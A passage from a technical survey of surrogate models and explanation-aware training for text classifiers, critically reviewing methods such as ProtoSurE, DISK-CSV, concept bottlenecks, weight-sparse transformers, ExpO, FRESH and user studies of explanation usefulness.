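The paper reports 0.192 for ProtoSurE's comprehensiveness, but the twelve results in that row average 0.175. On the fourth model, Mistral, integrated gradients had better sufficiency than ProtoSurE on all four data sets.

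ProtoSurE's lead is partly due to how the researchers adapted the other methods. SHAP and integrated gradients scored tokens, and the researchers averaged these scores within each sentence, so a long sentence with one decisive word can get a low score. None of the competing methods measured the effect of removing a whole sentence, although the test measures this. LIME with sentence masks would have been a stronger competitor.

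The same test on hotel reviews with GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model, gave ProtoSurE a comprehensiveness of 0.005, against 0.004 for GPT-4o-mini's own explanations and −0.020 for SHAP. ProtoSurE came first on every measure, but deleting the sentences it ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by only 0.005.

#### What a reader still can't see

A reader can check every multiplication ProtoSurE performs after it computes the similarities. But the similarities come from a deep text encoder, so part of the original problem remains, though in a smaller network. The explanation doesn't show why a sentence scores 0.92 rather than 0.60 on cleanliness.

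The readable part can also grow large. Several of the faithfulness measures kept improving up to 1,000 prototypes. A three-sentence review then produces 3,000 products for each class, and a reader who looks only at the largest three may miss most of the total. (Whether people can use even a short list of prototypes is a question for user tests.)

ProtoSurE's final step adds up the sentences' contributions as if they were independent, so it can't represent how the second sentence reverses the first in "My brother said the place was awful. He was wrong." The same problem occurs between words in "not bad".

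About one decision in ten has no valid explanation, because ProtoSurE gives a different label from the target. For the rest, the labels match, but the target may have reached its label in a different way. Wei and colleagues warn that the explanations are only as faithful as the surrogate's approximation of the target.

### DISK-CSV: a student that beats its teacher

*DISK-CSV* (Babiker, Kim and Goebel, 2021) uses a much simpler surrogate, trained at the same time as the target network. The surrogate consists of one vector for each class, plus the target's word vectors. To classify a text, it averages the text's word vectors and picks the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to that average.

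The class vectors learn from extra terms in the target's training objective. Leaving out a rescaling of the class vector, the loss is

$$L=L_{\text{target}}+\lambda_1\big(1-\cos(\bar x,v)\big)+\lambda_2\big(1-\cos(h,v)\big)-\lambda_3 D .$$

Here $\bar x$ is the average word vector of the text, $h$ is the target's last internal state, and $v$ is the vector of the class that the target predicts. The second term therefore moves $v$ towards texts that the target puts in this class, and the third moves it towards the target's internal summary of them. The last term rewards a larger distance $D$ between the class vectors.

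This surrogate is close to a linear model, because its similarity score is a sum over the $n$ words of the text:

$$\cos(\bar x,v)=\frac{1}{n\,\lVert\bar x\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i^{\top}v .$$

Each word's contribution depends on $x_i^{\top}v$. Babiker and colleagues instead report the cosine between the word's vector and $v$, which ignores the length of the word's vector. The score always has the right sign, but it understates the contribution of words with long vectors.

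#### Higher accuracy, unknown fidelity

The researchers tried six kinds of target network on four data sets, and the small classifier was more accurate than the target every time. On film reviews, for example, a transformer got 77.0% right and the small classifier 81.9%. Another data set contained notes from a telephone health service, and the task was to predict whether a nurse would recommend home care or the hospital. An LSTM (a type of recurrent network) got 60.1% right and the small classifier 71.7%. All the networks learned their word vectors from scratch, and the film reviews were limited to 50 words, so the targets were weak by modern standards.

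The small classifier also took 0.007 seconds per prediction, compared with 0.085 for the transformer. It has only about 3% fewer parameters, because both models consist mostly of word vectors.

Higher accuracy makes a surrogate a better replacement for its target, but it is a warning sign in an explanation, because a faithful copy would repeat the target's mistakes. Babiker and colleagues report accuracy on the true labels, not agreement with the target. On film reviews, the transformer trained with the extra terms was right 77.9% of the time and the small classifier 81.9%, so the two could agree on anything from 60% to 96% of reviews. The transformer's accuracy was 77.0% without the extra terms, which also suggests that these terms change the target, so the method can't explain a network that has already been trained.

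The comparison with LIME has a similar problem, because it tested the small classifier's predictions. Deleting the words that DISK-CSV ranked highest changed those predictions more than deleting LIME's top words did. This result supports reading a simple model directly instead of fitting LIME to it, but it provides no evidence about the original network.

DISK-CSV can also score phrases by averaging their word vectors before computing the cosine. However, some of the published scores are impossible under this rule. "Cold" scores 0.168 for home care and "fever" scores 0.933, but the two together score −0.532. If two vectors each have a positive cosine with a class, their average must too. These scores must come from different trained models or from a step beyond averaging, so they are poor evidence that the method handles phrases well.

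### Concept bottlenecks that follow a teacher

A concept bottleneck can serve as a surrogate if researchers fit it to the outputs of another network, usually called the teacher. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses a teacher to select the bottleneck's concepts. In one version for text, the teacher is a small network that reads the activations of the frozen language model Gemma. The candidate concepts come from a sparse autoencoder trained on the same kind of activations.

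AnyBottle adds one concept at a time. It fits the current concepts to the teacher's outputs by least squares and finds the texts with the largest remaining errors. In those texts, it looks for tokens that the teacher relies on and the bottleneck does not, and it considers only concepts that are active there. With $c_j$ for the activations of concept $j$ over all texts and $R$ for the remaining errors, it adds the concept with the highest score

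$$s_j=\frac{\lVert c_j^{\top}R\rVert}{\lVert c_j\rVert}.$$

On AG News, a collection of news items on four topics, 94 concepts were enough to reach a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) of 90.4%, 0.2 points below the teacher. A linear model over all 31,477 active features did no better. On sentences from medical abstracts, 100 concepts gave 76.0%, practically the same as the teacher.

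However, AnyBottle trains its final layer on the true labels, so the teacher determines which concepts are available but not how the final model weighs them. Two equally accurate models can still give different answers, and in one test the teacher and the final model clearly differed. An instruction-tuned model that classified medical sentences without further training reached about 28%, while the bottleneck model it guided reached 44%. Retraining the final layer on the teacher's answers would make AnyBottle a surrogate in the narrower sense, and its agreement with the teacher would then be worth measuring.

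The concepts also need names, so Stammer and colleagues had one language model describe each concept from the texts where it was most active. A second model used the description to predict how active the concept would be in other texts. The correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.47 on AG News and 0.53 on the medical sentences. The descriptions therefore account for only about a quarter of the variation, and the names are a rough guide to what each concept's activity measures.

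Stammer and colleagues list as a limitation that the bottleneck will reproduce any shortcut the teacher uses. For a surrogate this is desirable, because someone checking the teacher would want to find its shortcuts.

#### Random concepts can score almost as well

In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) tested whether accurate predictions show that the concepts match their names. Their bottlenecks convert the activations of a trained image network into concept scores, which a final layer uses to predict the class. For comparison, they replaced the concepts with meaningless random combinations of activations. Accuracy rose with the number of random combinations and approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Bottlenecks with real concepts were only slightly more accurate than those with the same number of random ones.

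A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network describes a bird with two numbers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the correct class depends on whether $a_1-a_2$ is above zero. Someone makes up two concepts, "wing" $=2a_1+a_2$ and "beak" $=a_1+3a_2$. The final layer can learn the weights 0.8 and −0.6, because

$$0.8\,(2a_1+a_2)-0.6\,(a_1+3a_2)=a_1-a_2 .$$

Every prediction is now correct because the final layer has undone the mixing, but the explanation in terms of wings and beaks is nonsense. Even with hundreds of activations, a moderate number of random concepts can preserve most of the information if the activations vary in only a few independent ways. Schmalwasser and colleagues assume that they do, based on earlier research.

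They then used artificial pictures of shapes with known colours and textures, so that they could check the concepts directly. In the last column of this table, they replaced the trained final layer with the correct rule for getting from true concepts to classes:

| How the bottleneck learned its concepts | Concepts correct | Classes correct, trained final layer | Classes correct, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
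| From the task's own pictures | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| From very different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| From an object detector's labels | 85% | 100% | 4% |
| From true labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |

With 36 classes, guessing would be right 3% of the time. The trained final layer completely hid the faulty concepts. Random labelling errors did little harm because they averaged out, but the bottleneck learned the detector's errors because they were systematic.

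#### What follows for text

The algebra in the bird example also applies to text, because a text encoder produces lists of numbers too, and a final layer can undo a random mixture of them just as well. Schmalwasser and colleagues fitted their final layers to true labels, but the same layer could learn a teacher's answers instead. High fidelity is therefore weak evidence that the concepts in a text bottleneck match their names.

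The experiments don't show how many random concepts a text classifier would need, or that any particular set of text concepts is wrong. AnyBottle selects existing features and names them afterwards, so a mismatch would appear as a poor description rather than a hidden error. ProtoSurE is closer to the image case because each similarity is, apart from a rescaling, a weighted sum of the numbers in the sentence embedding. A classifier with enough random prototypes might therefore also agree with the target. Comparing ProtoSurE with a version that uses random prototypes would show how much its agreement depends on the prototypes that readers see.

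### Are generators of reasons surrogates?

Danilevsky and colleagues counted two other kinds of network as surrogates with an explainability-aware design, both of which write their reasons as ordinary sentences. In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) built CAGE for multiple-choice questions, such as what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. They asked people to explain the correct answers and trained a language model, GPT, to write similar explanations. A separate BERT classifier then chose an answer.

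In the main version, GPT writes its explanation from the question and the choices, before there is an answer. BERT reads the explanation together with the question. This raised accuracy from 63.8% to 72.6%, so the explanations influence the predictions. But the explanation is not a true bottleneck that all information must pass through, because BERT also has the question. It may answer from the question alone or pick up a single useful word from the explanation.

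In the other version, which Rajani and colleagues call rationalization, GPT gets the answer first and then completes a sentence of the form "the answer is this because". Suppose two classifiers both answer "have fun", one because of "friends" and the other because of a quirk in its training data. GPT would write the same explanation for both, since it receives only the question, the choices and the answer.

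The main version is better described as a self-explaining system with a partial bottleneck, and the other as a source of plausible reasons. Neither is a surrogate in the narrower sense, because no step compares GPT's explanations with BERT's behaviour.

In *Towards Explainable NLP*, Liu, Yin and Wang (2018) trained a single framework to classify texts and write detailed explanations at the same time, so there is no separate target network for a surrogate to copy. They built two data sets of summaries, ratings and reasons, and a training method meant to make the explanations more reasonable. But a reasonable explanation may only be plausible, since the framework could learn to write good reasons for labels that it reaches in another way.

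Written reasons can still form a surrogate if researchers fit them to a network's outputs. Kalibhat and colleagues fitted their constitutions this way, using wrong predictions as feedback, but CAGE has no such step.

### Sparse transformers linked by bridges

ProtoSurE and AnyBottle leave a deep encoder unexplained. A more ambitious surrogate would be readable throughout. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI attempted this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers in which almost all weights are zero, so each part connects to only a few others. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

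The models learn to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers search for the smallest set of parts, called a circuit, that still does the task when all other parts are frozen at their average activation. These circuits are about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense transformers that predict code equally well. One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, using nine connections. One part detects the opening mark, another records whether it was single or double, and an attention head copies this record to the end of the string.

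A readable model trained on its own is not an explanation of any other model. The researchers therefore link a sparse model to a finished dense one with bridges, placed before every attention layer and every MLP. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which converts them back. They train the bridges and the sparse model together with three kinds of objective:

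- The sparse model should predict code well by itself.
- The encoders and decoders should reproduce the activations on the other side accurately.
- Mixed runs, which start in one model and cross a bridge to finish in the other, should give nearly the same next-token probabilities as the dense model.

The mixed runs make this a stricter match than agreement on final answers. Suppose the dense model has recorded the type of quotation mark by its fifth layer, but the sparse model computes it only in its last layer. A run that crosses from sparse to dense after the fifth layer would lack the information it needs, and the training would penalise the result. A sparse model that reaches the right answers through a different order of steps should therefore do worse than one that follows the dense model's order.

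The evidence for this part of the work is still thin. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI describe their results on existing dense models as preliminary, and the 16-fold difference in circuit size comes from sparse models trained without bridges. One finding about dense models is encouraging. A sparse circuit for counting brackets averages over the whole text, so the researchers predicted that long lists would weaken its signal and cause errors. Both the sparse model and dense models of similar ability made these errors.

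Size is the main obstacle. Sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and the researchers haven't been able to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them readable. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. If so, a sparse surrogate of a large language model would leave out much of what the target can do.

Even a small sparse model is far from fully explained. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested an automated method for describing what single weights do. Of the nonzero weights with a large effect on predictions, the method found an interpretable description for at most 20–30% in sparse models and 0–3% in dense ones.

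## Can a network be trained so that a simple explanation describes it accurately?

When a network is too complicated for a simple surrogate to fit well, researchers who control the training can change the network instead. The mildest methods add a penalty to ordinary training, and more drastic ones give the network only the words that will serve as its explanation. Lyu and colleagues describe mixed evidence on how such training affects accuracy. Some studies found that more interpretable models were less accurate, while others found that explanations improved accuracy, especially when training data were scarce.

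### Penalising networks that are hard to imitate

Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, fit a surrogate much like LIME's during training and penalise the network if the fit is poor. For a training example $x$, their method, explanation-based optimisation (ExpO), draws $m$ altered copies $x'_1,\dots,x'_m$. It runs the network $f$ on them and fits a linear model with coefficients $\beta$ to the outputs. The penalty is the average squared error of this fit:

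$$R(x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(f(x'_j)-\beta^{\top}x'_j\right)^2 .$$

Training minimises the ordinary loss plus $\gamma R(x)$, where a larger $\gamma$ puts more weight on making the network easy to explain. Plumb and colleagues tested this on seven tasks of predicting a number from a table and on predicting deaths in hospital. In these three results, the network's error is measured against the true values, which have a variance of 1, and LIME's error is measured against the network's outputs near a test input.

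| Task | Network's error, ordinary training | Network's error, ExpO | LIME's error, ordinary training | LIME's error, ExpO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.140 | 0.057 |
| Wine quality | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.033 | 0.0025 |
| Release year of songs | 0.583 | 0.557 | 0.117 | 0.029 |

LIME described the ExpO networks much better, with almost no loss of accuracy. When predicting hospital deaths, the networks were 83.4% accurate with the penalty and 83.0% without it. Two standard penalties on large weights had no clear effect on the explanations, so the improvement comes from penalising the poor fit.

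None of these tasks involved text, where this training could reduce accuracy more. In the "not bad" example, with LIME-style masks as the altered copies, every prediction of the linear fit was off by 0.175, so the penalty would be about 0.031. If training removed the penalty completely and left the other three outputs unchanged, a linear surrogate would describe the network perfectly. But the network would then give "not bad" a probability of 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 of being positive, and so wrongly classify the phrase as negative.

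ExpO also needs at least as many altered copies as there are features, or the linear model fits them exactly and the penalty is zero. For a review with 300 distinct words, that means more than 300 extra runs for a single training example. Plumb and colleagues offer a version that needs less computation because it varies one feature at a time, but it wouldn't work with word deletion, because a word is either present or absent and a straight line fits any two points exactly.

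*Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) introduces tree regularisation, which penalises a network during training if only a large decision tree can imitate it. The method fits a tree to the network's outputs, as TREPAN does, and calculates the average number of tests applied to an input in the tree. This number doesn't change smoothly with the network's weights, so ordinary training can't reduce it directly. Wu and colleagues therefore train a small second network to estimate the number from the weights, and penalise the estimate.

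They used recurrent networks to predict outcomes for patients with sepsis or HIV, and to detect certain consonants in speech recordings. On two sepsis outcomes, when the trees used 2 to 10 questions per example on average, their networks had an AUC 0.05 to 0.1 higher than networks trained with standard penalties whose trees were equally short. Across all tasks, the trees agreed with their networks on 81% to 93% of test examples. These rates are hard to judge without knowing how often each network gives its more common answer.

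The decision tree that describes a network can still be too long for most people to want to follow. A recurrent network that predicted, with an AUC of 0.88, which patients would need mechanical ventilation required a tree with an average of 60 questions per prediction. Combining the network with a simpler statistical model reduced this to 28.

Of these experiments, the one on speech is the closest to language, but its inputs were acoustic measurements rather than words. A small tree that took words as inputs could check only a few of them. In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu and Parbhoo (2019) later allowed a separate small tree for each of several predefined groups of inputs. For text, this might mean one tree for film reviews and another for car reviews, so that "unpredictable" could count differently in each. They tested the method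 on toy examples and medical data.

A network that suits one kind of surrogate may not suit another. Plumb and colleagues found that LIME explains small decision trees poorly, presumably because a tree's output jumps at each threshold. Tree regularisation could therefore make a network easier to summarise with a tree but harder to explain with LIME.

### Making missing words a normal input

Deletion tests and LIME both run the network on texts with gaps, which may be unlike anything in its training data. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) removes this problem by training the network on such texts. Hase and colleagues had done something similar with a fixed number of missing tokens. Madsen and colleagues leave half of each training batch intact. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and replace that share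 of its tokens, chosen at random, with the mask token.

They trained RoBERTa this way on 16 classification data sets. Accuracy on intact texts did not fall, although training took about twice as many passes through the data. When every token was masked, the only evidence left was the length of the text, so a network should do at least as well as always guessing the most common label. The new networks did, but ordinary ones did worse. In a statistical test of internal activations, masked texts consistently appeared normal only in the new networks, with exceptions on a few data sets when every token was masked. Such a test can detect abnormal inputs but can't prove that inputs are normal.

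Madsen and colleagues then used masking to compare nine explanation methods. They masked the most important tokens, recomputed the scores, and repeated this until every token was masked. Masking guided by a faithful explanation should lower accuracy faster than random masking. The table gives the average extra drop in accuracy compared with random masking, in percentage points, on sentences from film reviews. Signed scores distinguish tokens that support the label from tokens that oppose it, while absolute scores ignore the direction.

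| Explanation | Signed scores | Absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| Masking one token at a time | 51.6 | 16.6 |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that explanations based on masking are consistently the most faithful. The size of their lead depends on whether the scores are signed, because signed scores show which tokens support the label, and masking only those can push the network towards the opposite answer. With absolute scores, the lead is 2.9 points. On a set of reasoning puzzles, integrated gradients did as well as the masking-based explanations with either kind of score. The test itself masks tokens, which may favour explanations that do the same.

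LIME was not among the nine methods, but it should also benefit from masked training if it replaces words with the mask token instead of deleting them. Masked training wouldn't help a linear model capture interactions such as the one in "not bad", however. The experiment also can't show how much masked training improves explanations, because the masking test isn't valid for an ordinary network.

### Building the local model into the network

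Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, give the network the form of a linear surrogate:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i(x)\,h_i(x).$$

Each $h_i(x)$ is a feature that a person can understand, such as a concept score or an input value. A deep network computes the coefficients $\theta_i(x)$, which can differ for every input.

This form alone explains nothing. A network could produce its output of 0.70 for "not bad" as 0.70 + 0, as 0.35 + 0.35 or as 5 − 4.3, and the coefficients would say nothing about the effect of removing a word. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore add a penalty:

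$$\left\lVert \nabla_x f(x)-\theta(x)^{\top}J_h(x)\right\rVert .$$

The first term describes how the output responds to small changes in the input. The second describes how the output would respond if the coefficients were constant, where $J_h$ describes how the features respond to the same changes. If the two terms are close, the coefficients also hold for nearby inputs, which is what LIME is meant to achieve by fitting a model after the network is trained.

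The built-in version can be much more accurate. Plumb and colleagues trained such a network on breast cancer data and measured how well different explanations predicted its output near a test input. The average squared error was 0.00003 for the network's own coefficients and 0.013 for LIME's.

The loss of accuracy varied. On handwritten digit recognition, accuracy fell from 99.11% without the penalty to 98.7% with the strongest penalty. On the breast cancer data, Plumb and colleagues found that the self-explaining network was clearly less accurate than an ExpO network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ran tests only on tables and images, and named language as a next step. Text would probably need a different penalty, because a word can't change by a small amount.

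*SELFEXPLAIN* (Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) adds two explanation layers to each of two similar language networks, RoBERTa and XLNet. A grammatical parser divides each sentence into phrases, and the method represents each phrase as the average of its word vectors.

One layer estimates what the network would predict without a given phrase. If the probability of "positive" is 0.95 for the whole sentence and the layer estimates 0.60 without "good soup", the phrase scores 0.35. This resembles a deletion test, except that the network never reads the shortened sentence. The layer bases its estimate on the difference between the phrase's vector and the whole sentence's vector, and both vectors mix information from all the words.

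The other layer retrieves the phrases from the training data most similar to the sentence, much as ProtoSurE finds similar prototypes. Rajagopal and colleagues call these phrases influential, but similarity doesn't show that removing them from the training data would change the prediction.

The layers hardly reduced accuracy. RoBERTa's accuracy on film-review sentences rose from 94.8% to 95.1%. Across five data sets and both networks, accuracy fell only once, from 96.6% to 96.4%.

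This is partly because the final answer doesn't depend on the explanations. It comes from a separate layer that reads the vector for the whole sentence, so removing both explanation layers after training wouldn't change any prediction. The explanation layers are therefore closer to surrogates that share the network's internal vectors than to a bottleneck. Their fidelity is high. On film reviews, agreement with the final layer, measured by F1, was 96.6% for the phrase layer and 100% for the retrieval layer.

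The reasons given for a label can still look wrong. One review calls a film "corny, schmaltzy and predictable" but "heart warming", and the network labels it positive. The top-ranked phrases are "corny", "schmaltzy" and "of heart". Either the network treats "corny" as praise or the scores are misleading, and we can't tell which from agreement on the label. But removing the top phrases from 50 sentences lowered the network's accuracy by about 14%, so the top-ranked phrases affect its predictions at least some of the time.

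### Letting the network read only its explanation

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, make the prediction depend on the explanation. Their method, FRESH, has three steps:

1. Train a scoring network on complete texts and compute an attribution for each token, for example from attention, gradients or LIME.
2. Keep only the highest-scoring tokens, or the highest-scoring unbroken passage, as the rationale.
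3. Train a separate final network on the rationales alone, and use it for all predictions.

The final network receives only the rationale, so it can't have used any other part of the text. This holds even if the attributions describe the scoring network badly. For example, the scoring network might rely on "characters" while its attention weights favour "never". If the rationale is "never", the final network read only that word, even though the scoring network relied on "characters".

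The restriction can reduce accuracy substantially. Rajagopal and colleagues report results for film-review sentences that average 17 words, with rationales limited to 20% of the text, or about three words. Accuracy was 90% with the full text, 81% with rationales chosen by attention, and 70% at best with rationales chosen by gradients. Two older methods, which train the selecting and predicting parts together, reached at most 74% and 60%.

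FRESH doesn't show how the final network uses the rationale. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola make this objection to rationale methods in general, because a complex network still processes the selected words. In FRESH, that network is a BERT model, so a reader who sees the rationale "not bad" has to guess how it combined the two words.

The selected words also don't show why they were chosen. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes a selector that classifies a text as negative because it mentions Iran, then passes only the word "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor bases its answer on that word, so the reader can't see that "Iran" determined the outcome. Camburu and colleagues' handshake is a similar problem. FRESH trains its parts separately, so they can't develop a private code, but its scoring network still reads the whole text before anything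 is selected.

A rationale can also encode the label. When Rajagopal and colleagues trained a new classifier on the training phrases that SELFEXPLAIN retrieves, it reached 93% accuracy, three points more than with the full text. They suggest that the phrases help clarify the sentence. But the retrieval layer learns to predict the label, so it could retrieve positive phrases for any sentence it classifies as positive, and the new classifier could infer that classification from them. The high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the phrases explain the original decision.

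*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) urges caution about calling rationale models inherently interpretable. In *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023), Storek, Subbiah and McKeown add noise between the selector and the predictor to discourage implausible rationales. They report more plausible rationales and higher accuracy.

*This Reads Like That* (2023) summarises Jacovi and Goldberg's alternative, which is to classify the full text first and then add words to the rationale until the rationale alone leads to the same answer. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) train a network to find such a rationale directly. The network reads the full input and returns a label for it and a score for each token. Tokens that score above a threshold form the rationale. The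 network then runs again with the other tokens masked, and training penalises a changed label or a long rationale.

Bassan and colleagues report that their networks are about as accurate as ordinary ones on images and text. Anyone can check a rationale by running the network once more on the masked input, which is the kind of input it was trained on. However, the original prediction used the full text, so a sufficient rationale may leave out words that also affected it. For example, in a review containing both "dreadful" and "unwatchable", either word alone might be enough to produce the same prediction.

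### Trees that pass on difficult cases

Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, use the network for only some inputs. A small tree handles each input first, and each of its end points either gives a label or defers to the network. In one version, an end point with $n$ training cases defers if the network's errors plus $\lambda n$ is less than the tree's errors. Suppose 100 cases reach an end point, where the tree gets 20 wrong and the network 5. With $\lambda=0.1$, the network's errors plus $\lambda n$ is 5 + 10 = 15, which is less than 20, so the end point defers. With $\lambda=0.2$, the sum is 25, so the end point gives a label.

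When the tree makes a prediction, the questions in the tree are the actual basis for it, so there is no need to measure fidelity. When the tree defers, the user knows that there is no explanation. This addresses Rudin's complaint that users of a 90% accurate surrogate can't tell which explanations are wrong.

Schwartz and colleagues also placed such a tree after a concept bottleneck for identifying birds in photographs. With at most eight questions per bird, it matched the accuracy of a bottleneck model that ended in a 60,000-parameter network, and it classified 57% of cases itself. As in other concept bottlenecks, a deep network still has to derive the concepts from the input.

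### Is it still the network that people wanted explained?

For someone choosing a network for future use, the change is mostly an advantage. Vidal and Ferry see the Rashomon effect as an opportunity to choose the most transparent of several equally accurate models. Madsen and colleagues add the condition that the network people test must also be the one they deploy.

A retrained network is of little help to someone who wants to know why an existing network rejected an application last year. Even if the new network is equally accurate, it may make different mistakes. The film-review networks with accuracies of 90% and 81% must disagree on at least 9% of the sentences. Running the old and new networks on the same texts would show how often their answers differ, but even if the answers always matched, the networks might compute them in different ways.

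## Do surrogate and combined explanations help people predict or check a model?

In experiments with text, surrogate explanations have not clearly helped people predict a network's answers. One kind of surrogate helped people edit a text so that the network became less confident. When people made decisions with a network's advice, explanations sometimes made them more likely to follow the advice even when it was wrong. Most of these experiments used networks that are small by current standards.

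### Predicting a network's answers

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) compared five kinds of explanation. Two were local surrogates, LIME and Anchors. The third came from a prototype network, which shows the stored example most similar to the input. The fourth, a decision-boundary explanation, changes an input step by step until the network's answer flips. The fifth combined the other four.

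They measured simulatability in two ways. The forward test has four rounds:

1. Participants study 16 examples with the true labels and the network's answers.
2. They predict the network's answers to 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They study the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predict the answers to the same new inputs again.

In the counterfactual test, participants see an input, its true label, the network's answer and an edited version of the input. They predict the network's answer to the edited version, first without an explanation and then with an explanation of the original answer.

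Several controls make these tests stricter than earlier ones. The forward test never explained the inputs whose outputs participants had to predict, because a LIME explanation includes the predicted probability and would give away the answer. Participants' predictions without explanations served as the baseline. The network was wrong on half of the inputs, so participants couldn't succeed by guessing the true label. They also had to answer every question, so a method couldn't look good by covering only the easy cases. However, participants saw everything twice, so practice could account for part of any gain.

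The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and they gave 2,166 responses. Some predicted how a network would classify sentences from film reviews, and others worked with a table of personal data used to predict income. On the film reviews, participants were right 62.7% of the time without explanations. The changes below combine both tests, and the ratings are on a scale from 1 to 7. (The paper prints one number for each interval, which fits its p-values only as a half-width.)

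| Explanation | Change in accuracy on film reviews (points) | 95% interval | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 | −8.6 to +10.6 | 4.78 |
| Anchors | +1.71 | −7.7 to +11.1 | 3.86 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | −6.0 to +13.4 | 4.45 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 | −15.2 to +11.3 | 3.85 |
| Composite | +3.80 | −7.3 to +14.9 | 4.47 |

None of these changes is statistically significant, but the explanations may still have had an effect. The interval for LIME makes a gain of 15 points unlikely, but a gain or loss of 5 points would fit the data. We also can't rank the methods from these results, because the differences between them are much smaller than the intervals. If the true gain from prototypes is 3.68 points, it would take about seven times as much data to get an interval that just excludes zero.

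Prototypes raised accuracy by 9.53 points in the counterfactual test (p = .032). This figure pools the film reviews with the income data, so it isn't a result for text alone. The paper's two main tables contain 20 comparisons, and about one in 20 would fall below .05 by chance if no explanation had any effect. In the forward test, accuracy with prototypes fell by 2.64 points, which was not significant. Participants found it hard to remember what they had learned from the examples, so prototypes may help only when they appear next to the input. The only other significant result was a gain of 11.25 points for LIME on the income data.

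One counterfactual question shows how an accurate local explanation can be useless for an edited input. The network labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and the network labelled it negative. The anchor for the original was the single word "bittersweet", so it did not apply to the edited sentence and could not help participants predict the new label. Only 7 of 13 responses to this question were correct after participants had seen explanations.

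The composite was among the two highest-rated explanations for both kinds of data, but it did not clearly help. Hase and Bansal also checked whether participants predicted better after explanations they had rated more highly. On film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Asking people to rate an explanation is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether it helps them.

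### Words that give away the answer

LIME looks much better in a test without these controls. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) compared nine methods on small convolutional networks, which detect short phrases. One network sorted product reviews by sentiment, and another sorted scientific abstracts by subject. The participants were 367 crowd workers for the reviews and 121 people with university training for the abstracts.

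Besides LIME, the methods included decision trees fitted to the network's final layers. These trees take the phrases the network detects as inputs. The method explains a prediction by listing the phrases tested along the tree's path to its answer.

In three tasks, participants chose the better of two networks from the words each had relied on, guessed a network's answer from up to three words or phrases, and guessed the true class of a text when the network was unsure. Correct answers scored 1 if confident and 0.5 if hesitant, and wrong answers scored −1 if confident and −0.5 if hesitant. Each cell gives the average score for product reviews, then for abstracts.

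| Task | LIME | Decision trees | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better network | −0.02 / 0.03 | −0.05 / −0.13 | 0.02 / −0.11 |
| Guess the network's answer | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.64 / 0.51 | 0.06 / 0.07 |
| Guess the true class | 0.02 / −0.02 | 0.10 / −0.11 | 0.05 / 0.01 |

LIME's high scores on the second task don't show that people learned how the network works, because LIME chose words that supported the network's answer, and those words partly reveal it. A method that picked "excellent" whenever the answer was positive would also score well, even if that word had not affected the network's answer. Participants never had to predict the network's answer for a new text.

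The other two tasks are closer to checking a model, and neither surrogate helped much. On product reviews, participants couldn't use LIME's words to tell the better network (F1 score 0.90) from the worse one (0.81). In the third task, they saw the network's answer, its probability, and evidence for and against the answer, but not the text. With LIME's evidence on product reviews, they scored 0.50 when the network was right and −0.45 when it was wrong, so they seem to have mostly followed the network.

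### Editing a text to change the answer

People may learn something useful about a network without being able to predict its answers. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tested this with 173 crowd workers. About 125 worked with a BERT classifier that detects fake hotel reviews, and the others with a simpler linear classifier. The BERT groups guessed BERT's label for a review, then edited the text to lower BERT's confidence without changing the review's opinion. They could see BERT's new output as they edited.

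Some groups saw explanations during 20 training reviews, but nobody saw them during the ten test reviews. One explanation came from a global surrogate, a linear model that was fitted to BERT's answers on about 13,700 other reviews and agreed with BERT on 88.2% of them. One group saw the linear model's coefficients as highlights in each training review, and another also saw lists of the 20 strongest words for each label. The guesses cover all the reviews, because participants always guessed before seeing an explanation. The last two columns cover only the test reviews.

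| Explanation during training | Correct guesses | Drop in BERT's confidence (points) | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
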